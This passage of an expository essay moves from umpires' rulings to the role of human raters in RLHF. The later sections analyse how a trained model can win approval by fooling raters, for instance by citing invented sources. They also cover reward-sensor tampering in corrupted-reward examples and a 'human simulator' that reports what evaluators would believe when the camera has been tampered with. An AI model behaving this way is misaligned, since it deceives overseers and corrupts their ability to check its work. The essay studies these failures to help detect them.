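Roberts's critics usually replied that judging is harder than umpiring, because the truth in baseball is clear-cut. Tallarita thinks they conceded too much. He argues that even calling balls and strikes requires interpretation, and that a pitch is not always a ball or a strike independently of somebody's judgment. But he rejects the view he finds in Klem and Fish, that umpires create balls and strikes as they please, and holds that there are right calls and bad calls.

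On Tallarita's account, an umpire who calls a strike compares the pitch with an ideal version of a strike. Besides expressing his own belief, the umpire claims that other people trying to make sense of the game ought to see the pitch as a strike too. A mixture of written rules, shared practices and unwritten principles about how people should play justifies this claim. Umpires, players, managers and fans argue about how these apply, and Tallarita thinks this argument is what makes a call good or bad.

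Some of Blake's examples support him. The rulebook he used did not define a checked swing, in which the batter starts to swing and stops, but everyone in the game accepted that it was a swinging strike only if the bat crossed the plane of home plate. Umpires also departed from the rules in the "neighborhood play". A fielder turning a double play is supposed to touch second base while holding the ball, but fielders often stood near the base instead, to avoid a collision with the sliding runner, and umpires called the runner out anyway. In a 2009 playoff game, umpire Jerry Layne refused to call the out because the shortstop's foot was several inches from the base when he threw. Layne's decision followed the rulebook but broke with custom, and the manager of the fielding side rushed out to argue.

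The neighborhood play shows that practice can determine which standard an umpire should apply, but it does not show that there is no fact about whether a play met that standard. Seeing where the shortstop's foot was required no interpretation of the game. Tallarita has a better case where the standard is vague, as with a strike zone that begins at "the hollow beneath the kneecap", or where people disagree about whether a written rule or a conflicting custom should prevail. He names as an opponent the legal scholar Ahmed Taha, who argues that calling balls and strikes is, and should be, strictly rule-based. The "always" in Tallarita's claim leaves them some common ground, because a pitch thrown behind the batter is a ball under any interpretation.

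Tallarita believes technology, including pitch tracking, is slowly encouraging a more mechanical idea of baseball. Roberts's description of umpires may eventually become accurate, but Tallarita thinks this would be because baseball had become a different game. Hart worried about a game losing its rule to the scorer's choices, while Tallarita fears the opposite change, in which measurement replaces the judgment the game used to depend on.

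### Room for exploitation

If a final ruling can be mistaken, someone can profit from the mistake. In Hart's ordinary game, a batsman who talks a tired scorer into recording an extra run gains a run he did not score. In the game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the batsman could gain a run in the same way, but he would not be exploiting an error, because the score is whatever the scorer records.

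A player can sometimes win a favorable verdict by a clever tactic that doesn't depend on the judge making an error. The strike zone varies with the batter's stance, and Blake notes that the rulebook did not define a legal stance. In theory, a batter who wanted a walk could squat until his zone almost disappeared, although the umpire might eject him for unsportsmanlike conduct. If the umpire called a ball on a pitch that would have been waist-high to a standing man, he would be reporting the fact correctly. The batter would have exploited the rule, whereas if he had stood normally and found some way to make good pitches look low, he would have exploited the umpire's errors. The league could stop the squatting by rewriting the definition, but that would not stop an umpire from misjudging where the ball went.

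On Tallarita's account, too, a batter can fool an umpire, since there are still bad calls, but proving that a call was bad may be harder. If the written rule and the practice conflict, the proof requires both a measurement of the pitch and an argument that the call was wrong by the standard the umpire should have used.

Hart's concession about frequent mistakes does not seem to help the exploiter. Hart allows that the game becomes scorer's discretion once the players accept enough wrong rulings, which would leave no wrong rulings to exploit. But he seems to have in mind players who can see that the scorer is ignoring the rule and who play on anyway, as baseball did with the lower strike zone. People who have not noticed the errors have not accepted them. They think the scorer is applying the rule, and they would object if they learned that he was not. A scorer whom one side has fooled all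 season has therefore been making mistakes, even if nobody has complained.

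## What human raters' labels are supposed to be

Hart's scorer has a scoring rule to apply, but a person paid to compare two chatbot answers may be told only to pick the better one. That leaves open whether she should go by her own taste, the company's wishes or the facts. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make this clear, and that their raters could be doing any of three jobs, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

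Suppose a rater has to say whether a joke about nuns is offensive. On the extension model, she stands in for the system's designers, who don't have time to label everything themselves. She should give the answer she thinks they would give, and if they later disagree, they have no reason to keep her label. Her label is evidential because the correct answer depends on what the designers think.

On the evidence model, a rater may know something that the designers do not. Her label might be evidence about a fact that holds whatever anyone believes, or about what a community believes or prefers. If the designers see nothing wrong with a joke but most raters find it offensive, the designers would be irrational to ignore the raters, though they would still have to decide what to do about the joke.

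On the authority model, the raters make that decision. Their labels give the designers a reason to act without first changing what they believe, much as Griffioen's umpire gives the runner an order rather than a report. This is the only model on which the raters' own verdict is constitutive. Coyne does not think a lone rater has such authority. The raters have to be a random or representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", and the designers have to consent, at least implicitly, to follow them. The group's discretion is also limited, since it has to apply some reasonable idea of offensiveness.

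One objection is that raters usually have to say whether an answer is harmful or helpful, which sounds like a request for information. Coyne replies that the questions are often so open, and the cases so hard, that answering is closer to deciding. He thinks a rater who is asked only which answer she prefers need not be giving evidence about anything. But she could still be giving evidence about her own preference, and could misreport it by clicking the wrong button. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether her label is treated as evidence of her preference or as a vote, since a voter who ticks the wrong box has still cast a vote.

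### How the job changes the work

Each of the three jobs requires different raters. Under extension, a developer should hire raters who will reproduce its designers' judgments, and drop those who often diverge from them. Raters who supply evidence about medicine need medical knowledge, but those who supply evidence about a community's views need no special knowledge if the pool resembles the community. Under authority, the pool has to be random or representative, because the raters have no other claim to decide for everyone else.

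Instructions can also favour one job over another. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" points to extension, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about a community. A developer could invite raters to use authority by asking whether the system should be able to produce the joke at all. A bare instruction to evaluate whether the joke is offensive fits all three models, so two raters could read it differently and disagree without either making a mistake.

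Developers commonly check raters' labels against "gold" labels that the designers wrote, or measure how often raters agree. Gold labels test extension, meaning whether raters judge as the designers would. Agreement is a reasonable sign of quality when raters are all aiming at a single target, such as the designers' opinion or a drug's toxicity. But it is a poor sign when raters should reflect a divided public, because a pool that agreed about everything would be unrepresentative.

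Aiming for high agreement among raters can also lead researchers to measure the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have considered accurate.

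The models also imply different ways of handling disagreement among raters. Suppose 70 of 100 raters call the joke offensive. Under extension, the developer can record "offensive" and treat the other 30 as having misjudged what the designers think. A majority label can also be defensible for an objective fact, because under certain conditions a majority of independent raters is more likely to be right than any one of them. If the labels are evidence about a community, however, the 70–30 split is the finding, and recording only "offensive" loses it. Under authority, the developer has to settle the disagreement fairly. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but Coyne notes that a minority with very different preferences may have a claim to extra weight, particularly if the same people would otherwise lose every vote.

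### What developers have said and done

Coyne looks for the three models in published accounts of training, relying mainly on how the researchers justified their choices. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, is explicit about extension: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and used a shared chat room to answer questions about difficult cases. When hiring, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

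Even this process was only partly extension. Applicants also had to rate their own ability to identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests OpenAI wanted some knowledge its researchers lacked. Raters also had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear by whose standard. Coyne thinks many instructions have this problem, and that it may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

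Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. They let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them for agreement. Coyne classes the resulting labels as evidence, partly because the researchers appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd". But the researchers wrote that they were testing training techniques and not trying to define the two words, so they may have had no settled view of what the labels were evidence of. They also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks weakened the independent judgment the workers had been hired for.

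Raters on a 2022 DeepMind project worked more like umpires, checking answers against specific rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne reads their labels as evidence about whether an answer broke a rule.

One of his examples of authority is jury learning, a method that Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. The system models each person who labelled the training data. Its operator then chooses which people or groups should determine the verdict, and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose whose judgments to follow.

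Coyne is right that this justification appeals to who the jurors are, not to whether they are correct. But the jurors do not deliberate or vote on a new comment. The system predicts what they would say, and the operator has picked the jury. In Rawls's gambling example, the result is fair only if the gamblers actually place their bets. By the same reasoning, a predicted vote lacks the authority of a real one.

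### Why the same raters cannot have authority and extend the designers

Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". Raters who have authority get it by representing the public independently of what the designers want. A developer that wants extension selects raters who agree with its staff, trains them on examples its staff have labelled, and overrules them when they disagree. Each step removes the independence that authority requires.

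Suppose a company recruits 500 people who match the national population and asks them which political topics its chatbot should discuss. It then drops the 200 who disagree most with its own staff and announces that the public has decided. The remaining 300 did not decide on the public's behalf, because the company chose them for their answers. Coyne worries that such a company could appear to pass on responsibility for what its chatbot says while keeping nearly all the control. He suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

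Designers always exercise some control, because they choose the question and the method of counting. Coyne compares them to a government that sets up an independent agency and then stays out of its decisions. The inconsistency therefore arises only when the same raters have to do both jobs on the same question. For example, a representative group could choose general principles, and an AI system could then apply them to particular answers. The group would have authority, and the system would extend the group's judgment instead of the designers'. Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public help write the principles for training a model, works somewhat like this.

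The other mixtures are less troublesome. Extension and evidence usually diverge, but they coincide if the designers want raters to find the truth. In that case the designers should choose raters for their knowledge of the subject rather than their knowledge of the designers. Evidence and authority can also go together, and Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. We may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because the jurors were randomly selected citizens.

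### Which labels have a fact behind them

Coyne chooses between the models by asking what kind of standard the rater is applying. If the rater is judging whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, the standard doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The evidential model is therefore the right one, and a rater who approves a dangerous dose is wrong no matter how many others agree with her.

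Coyne thinks that whether it is offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song depends on the community's standards, not on any objective fact. In the terms of the *Euthyphro*, the words are offensive because people find them so. But one rater's label does not make them offensive, since she is only one member of a very large community. Her label is an evidential verdict about the community's attitudes, and it can be wrong.

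Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks in a similar way, on a scale they take from earlier work. One end covers things anyone can observe, such as how many times the name "Susan" appears in a document. The middle covers tasks like classifying images, where guidelines help but some pictures are ambiguous. The other end covers tasks like identifying sexist language, for which people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll hold that items at that end have no single correct label, so a researcher should keep the disagreement rather than resolve it. This is compatible with Coyne's view of offensiveness, because even if "is this sexist?" has no correct answer, there may still be a correct answer to how many people in a given population think so.

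In his political case, Coyne considers whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He wavers over whether the case has a factual answer, apparently because it combines two questions. The first is who won, which is a matter of fact. Joe Biden did, and a rater who marks the opposite claim as accurate is wrong. The second is whether the chatbot should say so or stay out of political disputes, which is a matter of policy. Coyne would leave that decision to a representative group with authority, because it affects the public and reasonable people disagree about it.

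His last case is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. He thinks the designers may choose, since it is their product and no one else has standing to object. A rater's label is then evidential, because it is evidence of what the designers want. If they want whatever tone their customers like, the label is evidence of what the customers like.

A single label for "the better answer" can combine all of these. The rater who chose the longer answer about Paris may have liked its tone and failed to check its date, and nobody can tell from her label which one decided her choice. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters and checks, but admits that this costs more and that someone must still decide how much each question should count.

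### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rater often has no view to report, whether about the facts, the community or what she would like. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

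Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in AI training data by searching PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, for cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In one, a rater typed "Hello", the chatbot greeted her and offered to help, and she scored the same reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

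They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

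These figures do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the scores had already diverged in all 44 cases. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgment about what a person could care about. A rater who had just read a warmer greeting might sensibly give a plain one a lower score. Still, scores ranging from 10 to 100 for the same greeting are poor evidence of anything the rater values.

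Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Raters who score nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent, though, which could by itself produce part of the gap in scores. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, but the new verdicts may not have been better, and the researchers leave open whether removing these raters would improve a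 reward model. Consistency tests also miss, for example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

A non-attitude still works as a label. Training treats the greeting's score of 100 as the right answer, just as it would a considered judgment, even though the score isn't evidence of anything and the rater who gave it never meant to decide anything.

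### Whether people are the source of their own values

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing about combining human and AI raters to supervise advanced systems, argued that people would always have to contribute something because they are "definitionally" more accurate than machines on questions of human values. A commenter objected that this holds only for easy questions. People answer differently in different contexts, and they sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them. If their answers are this unstable, asking people may not be the way to find out what they value.

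Bridgers and colleagues replied that people can misstate their own values under time pressure or without relevant knowledge. But they argued that a human value has to be one that people hold, so people remain the source of information about it, however hard that information is to get. The commenter accepted this point. It is a weaker claim than the original, since a source of information can be unreliable, and it makes a rater's label evidential even about her own values.

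Bridgers and colleagues still disagreed with the commenter about whether people need to be consulted. They imagined a panel that reviews an AI system's proposed principles and sends back criticisms. The commenter replied that a sufficiently good system could predict what the panel would say, which would make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate without consulting people. The commenter has a point if the panel is there to supply evidence, because an accurate prediction would supply the same evidence, though somebody has to establish that it is accurate. But a predicted vote can't replace an actual one if the panel has authority.

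There may also be no settled values to predict. The blog post *value learning in the absence of ground truth* argues that the values we act on change with small changes in context. For example, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. That example alone does not show that there is no right answer, since the right answer can depend on the circumstances. The post makes a better case with two people who both want the last cookie and have no common scale for comparing how much each would enjoy it. If they agree that one of them should have it, their agreement settles who should, and they could as easily have agreed on the other person.

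### Complaining when there is no fact

Suppose a representative panel decides which of two tones a chatbot should use, and no fact makes either tone correct. Someone who thinks the developer exploited the panel cannot say that the panel chose the wrong tone.

She can still say that something corrupted the procedure. Perhaps the developer paid some of the members, or one person voted under forty names. Rawls's bets produced a fair result only if nobody cheated, and a vote has similar conditions. Her complaint is about how the panel reached its verdict, so she does not need a correct verdict to compare it with.

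She can also object to letting the panel's verdict define the outcome. The blog post *Learning values, or defining them?* gives the example of a 1986 World Cup match in which Diego Maradona scored against England with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. If the official result defines victory, a team can win by breaking the rules where the referee cannot see. According to the post, one should then ask whether that is acceptable for the definition's purpose. It argues that researchers who assume people have "true" values tend to skip this question because they treat every flaw in their method as an error in measuring those values.

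A developer can win over a panel of raters without breaking any rule. Suppose the raters choose a flattering tone after five minutes with a chatbot, but would have chosen a plainer one if they had used it for a month and known that the developer had tuned the flattering one to please them. An objection to their verdict would then appeal to what the same raters would say if they were informed and under no pressure. Philosophers often define what is good for a person in a similar way, by what she would want if she were well informed rather than by what she wants now. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it.

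The philosopher David Enoch objects that improving a judge makes sense only if there is something for her to get right. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes his comparison with a watch. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because the watch can show the wrong time. If it were three o'clock because the watch showed three, we would not have that reason to care about the battery. Likewise, if an answer is better because the rater prefers it, it is hard to see why she should be well informed first. Anyone who insists that she should be seems to believe that one answer was already better before she chose.

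Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. These precautions help her respond to the ice cream as it really is, and we can take them without thinking that one flavour is best independently of what she likes. Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

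Sobel's answer seems to show that the complaint does not need an independent fact about which tone is better. But the answer still relies on a fact about the panel's informed verdict, the one it would have given after a month of use. That verdict does not depend on what the panel said after five minutes, so the actual verdict can be wrong about it. Anyone who appeals to the informed verdict is treating the label as evidence of it, even if the label also settles which tone the chatbot uses.

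That fact may be hard to establish, because nobody has observed the informed verdict and people can disagree about how much information is enough. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses an extreme version of this problem, which Sobel raised. To judge which life would be best for her, a person might have to hold the experience of every life she could lead in her mind at once. Sobel has since come to doubt that his view requires this, and a judge of two chatbot tones would need far less information. But more information might not help the rater who gave the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, because she may have no preference for it to reveal.

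## Why the labels do not show that the judge was exploited

The labels from a training run cannot show whether the model earned its approvals or exploited the raters. Each label is a 1 if the rater approved the answer and a 0 if she did not. The reason these labels are not enough depends on whether the verdicts were constitutive or evidential.

If the verdicts were purely constitutive, like the panel's choice of a tone for the chatbot, there was no error for the labels to record. The labels would not reveal a corrupt vote either, because a vote the developer paid for looks the same in the file as any other.

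If the verdicts were evidential, some may have been wrong, but wrong and right approvals both appear as a 1. A rater who approves a dangerous dose of a medicine does so because she thinks it is safe, and she would not have approved it if she had known she was mistaken.

A reader can't tell from the file whether a verdict is constitutive or evidential, just as someone watching only Hart's scorer might not know which game the players were playing. But exploiting a judge requires an error, so the labels that matter here are those about an underlying fact, such as whether an answer is correct.

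### Two models with the same approval rate

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, a the rate at which raters approve correct answers, and b the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Then

approval rate = a·p + b·(1 − p)

Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its answers right, and raters approve 90 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 54 correct and 8 wrong, so the approval rate is 62 per cent.

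The developer now trains two copies of this model to win more approval. One copy learns the subject better and answers 85 per cent of questions correctly, while the raters are as hard to fool as before. The other learns nothing about the subject but gets better at making wrong answers look right, so raters approve 63.75 per cent of them.

| | Original model | Improved model | Persuasive model |
|---|---|---|---|
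| Correct answers (p) | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Approval of correct answers (a) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approval of wrong answers (b) | 20% | 20% | 63.75% |
| Overall approval rate | 62% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong answers among 50 approved ones | about 6 | about 2 | about 16 |

The developer sees only the overall approval rate, which is 79.5 per cent for both copies. That gives her one equation with three unknowns. She was also hoping for a higher approval rate, so the increase gives her no reason to be suspicious.

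Someone can tell the two models apart by independently checking the facts in 50 approved answers from each. She should find about 2 wrong answers from the improved model and about 16 from the persuasive one. The sample is small, but chance would seldom hide a gap that wide.

Even this check does not prove that the persuasive model caused the increase. Raters would also approve more wrong answers if they were tired, or if the developer had replaced them with less careful people. To rule out these explanations, the developer could give the same raters a mixture of answers from the original model and the trained one, without telling them which is which.

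### What several raters can reveal

Labels become more informative when several people rate the same answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed errors in patients' medical records. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the true answer.

A simple version with three raters shows how this is possible. Suppose Anna is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben 80 per cent and Carla 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Anna and Ben agree 74 per cent of the time, because both are right in 72 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 2 per cent. Anna and Carla agree 66 per cent of the time, and Ben and Carla 62 per cent. A researcher who sees only their labels can count these agreements but does not know anyone's accuracy.

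To work backwards, give each rater a score w, equal to twice her accuracy minus one, so that guessing at random scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If the errors are independent, then for any two raters

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = w₁ × w₂

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48 for Anna and Ben, 0.32 for Anna and Carla, and 0.24 for Ben and Carla. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Anna's score, 0.64. Her score is therefore 0.8, so the researcher has found, without looking up any answers, that her accuracy is 90 per cent.

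But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. If Anna were right only 10 per cent of the time, Ben 20 per cent and Carla 30 per cent, they would agree exactly as often. The researcher has to rule this out by assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual assumptions, which are that every rater is right at least half the time, that the raters' average accuracy is at least half, or that one particular rater is right at least half the time.

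Dawid and Skene's full method also allows a rater to be better at recognising correct answers than wrong ones. It starts with a guess about the true answers, for example the majority verdict, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The method still relies on the raters' errors being independent for any given true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes this as a simplification of reality that has led to the method being widely used to combine labels from crowds.

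If the assumption holds, three raters are enough to detect the persuasive model. Each rater approves a given wrong answer with a probability of 63.75 per cent, so all three approve it only about 26 per cent of the time. When correct answers are included, all three raters approve 54 per cent of the persuasive model's answers, against 62 per cent of the improved model's. Each rater approves 79.5 per cent of the answers from either model, but the raters disagree with each other more often about the persuasive model's answers.

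### When one argument fools everybody

A persuasive answer can fool all the raters for the same reason, rather than fooling each one independently. Suppose that of every 100 answers from the persuasive model, 60 are correct, 15 are plainly wrong, and 25 are wrong but cite an impressive source that does not exist. None of the raters looks up sources, so these 25 answers look correct to all of them. Each rater approves 90 per cent of them, the same rate as for correct answers, and 20 per cent of the plainly wrong ones. Overall, she still approves 63.75 per cent of the wrong answers.

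The raters now see 85 answers from this model that look right and 15 that look wrong, the same as for the improved model. The two models therefore produce the same approval rate, the same share of unanimous approvals and the same pattern of disagreements, however many raters there are. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that both models are 85 per cent correct. It would also estimate that the raters are highly accurate, because they are good at telling answers that look right from answers that look wrong.

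Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a more general result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. The paper covers panels of language models that classify text, but the same mathematics applies to people. If the raters' errors may depend on one another in any way, the labels are compatible with any share of correct answers from 0 to 100 per cent. The proof considers the case where raters give correct and wrong answers exactly the same mix of labels. The overall mix is then the same whatever the share of correct answers, so it carries no information about that share. Assuming that raters treat correct answers at least as favourably as wrong ones does not help, because equal treatment satisfies that assumption too.

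This is a worst case, and few developers think their raters are that blind. What they need is a limit on how blind the raters could be, and Chen and colleagues get one from outside measurements. If a is now the lowest approval rate that correct answers could have, b the highest that wrong answers could have, and A the overall approval rate, then

(A − b) / (1 − b) ≤ p ≤ A / a

Suppose the developer checked the original model's answers and found that a was 0.9 and b was 0.2. With an approval rate of 79.5 per cent, the formula puts the share of correct answers between 74 and 88 per cent. That range is right for the improved model but wrong for the persuasive model, which is correct only 60 per cent of the time. Training the persuasive model has raised b since the developer measured it. With the true value of b, the range would be 43 to 88 per cent, which is correct but too wide to be much use.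 The developer therefore has to check the raters on answers from the model in question, and repeat the check as training goes on.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far errors overlapped among nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, but they were all wrong on 51. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges with the same accuracy.

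Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this number above about 2.6. Accuracy-weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy that the panels lost to correlated errors.

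The human majority is an imperfect standard because the annotators disagreed on some items. The models labeled far more sentence pairs as contradictions than the annotators did. They may all have applied a broader definition of contradiction rather than misread the sentences. Either way, their labels would have misled a developer who wanted to know what people think.

Shared errors can have ordinary causes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reviews studies which found that language models' verdicts depend on the order of the responses and the wording of the prompt. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when a hidden factor influences all the judges, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible method no matter how many judges vote. Human raters can share a cause of error too. In *Open Problems and Fundamental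 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which people used flat images to judge whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it seemed to be in the right place. More raters looking at the same images would have made the same mistake.

Training on approval probably makes shared errors more common. A reward model learns from many raters' labels together, so one rater's unusual mistakes tend to be outvoted, while mistakes that most raters make become part of the reward. A language model trained for high reward can then gain more from the shared mistakes, which comparing raters cannot detect.

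Sometimes a record contains information besides the verdicts, such as the nationalities of judges and athletes, that researchers can use to detect bias. They have less evidence when a file contains only approvals.

### The same reward in opposite worlds

The problem is older than chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong. In one of its examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high reward while it lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

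In Everitt and colleagues' model, every state of the world has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, and a "corruption function" determines how the observed reward differs from the true one. They measured an agent's regret, which is how much true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. They proved that if every true reward function and every corruption function are possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

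The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.2 when it bakes a cake. In one world these readings are accurate. In the mirror world, the shower is really worth 0 and baking 0.8, but a faulty sensor reports 1 and 0.2. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other. Anna, Ben and Carla's labels also had a mirror image, in which all three were usually wrong.

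Everitt and colleagues did not find this result surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the reading and the truth. Their next, less obvious result concerns a more careful agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and tries to maximise the true reward. They constructed a set of worlds in which this does not help, even though at most two states have corrupt readings and the agent can move freely. The agent visits every state and stays in the one it estimates to be best. But the set also contains a world with identical readings in which that state is the worst and another is the best. If ten states could have corrupt readings, the careful agent can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 at every step for ever, and so can an agent that just seeks the highest reading.

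The careful agent fails because it can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so its only evidence of the shower's true reward is the reading it gets there. Everitt and colleagues show that it can do better if it can learn about one state while in another. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent can find the shower's true reward by observing the shower from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, because the majority of those must give correct readings. For example, if two states may be corrupt, observing the shower from five states is enough.

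The safe state serves as an independent check. The majority vote also depends on the limit q, because without an assumption like this the agent cannot distinguish a world where nothing is corrupt from one where everything is consistently corrupt. A developer has the same problem when all of its raters trust the same invented source.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), describes a similar problem about a system that answers questions. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each of many complicated plans, and people choose a plan by judging the predicted footage. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict the footage correctly, the system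 must in some sense have worked out that the camera would be showing something false. Christiano and colleagues asked how developers could train the system to report what it had worked out.

The natural approach is to train it on easy cases, where people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues described two systems that this training might produce. A direct translator works out what happened to the diamond and reports it in human terms. A human simulator, which is an evaluation simulator with a person as the evaluator, works out what someone watching the footage would believe. If the camera films a thief leaving with the diamond, both answer that it is gone. If the thief has tampered with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it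 is there.

If the people labelling the easy cases make a mistake, the human simulator gets the better training score, because it reproduces the mistake. If they never make one, the two systems give the same answers on all the training data, so they get the same score. Christiano and colleagues thought it was not obvious which system training would produce.

They considered adding more cameras and asking people to watch more closely. Both seemed sensible to them, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras. They also did not want to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

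### The 2026 theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into two theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally give an honest offside decision that is not truthful. If an infallible video review checks all his decisions after the match, and he earns a bonus for each correct one, he does best by always saying what he thinks most likely. Rewarding truthful decisions therefore gives him a reason to be honest.

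Developers do not have an infallible reviewer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. It earns a reward when its answer matches the label.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some question, the system's best guess about the engineer's label differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, every "robustly capable" agent, meaning one that always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. This is because the reward depends on matching the label, so when the two guesses differ, the best policy is to give the answer the engineer will accept.

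The engineer's mistakes are learnable in this sense only if the system can recognise some group of cases in which she is usually wrong, whatever her overall error rate. If she mislabels one snippet in ten at random, the best guess at her label is still the correct one, and an honest system does as well as any other. Suppose instead that she has trouble with one kind of bug that the system can recognise. If she passes 30 per cent of the snippets with that bug, the system should still call them incorrect, because she usually will too. If she passes 70 per cent of them, it does better by calling them correct.

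Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code written to hide subtle faults. A system that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts her label (an evaluation simulator) would give the same answers and earn the same reward throughout training, and would differ only on the deceptive code. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Better labels on the same training cases would not help, because the labels are already perfect.

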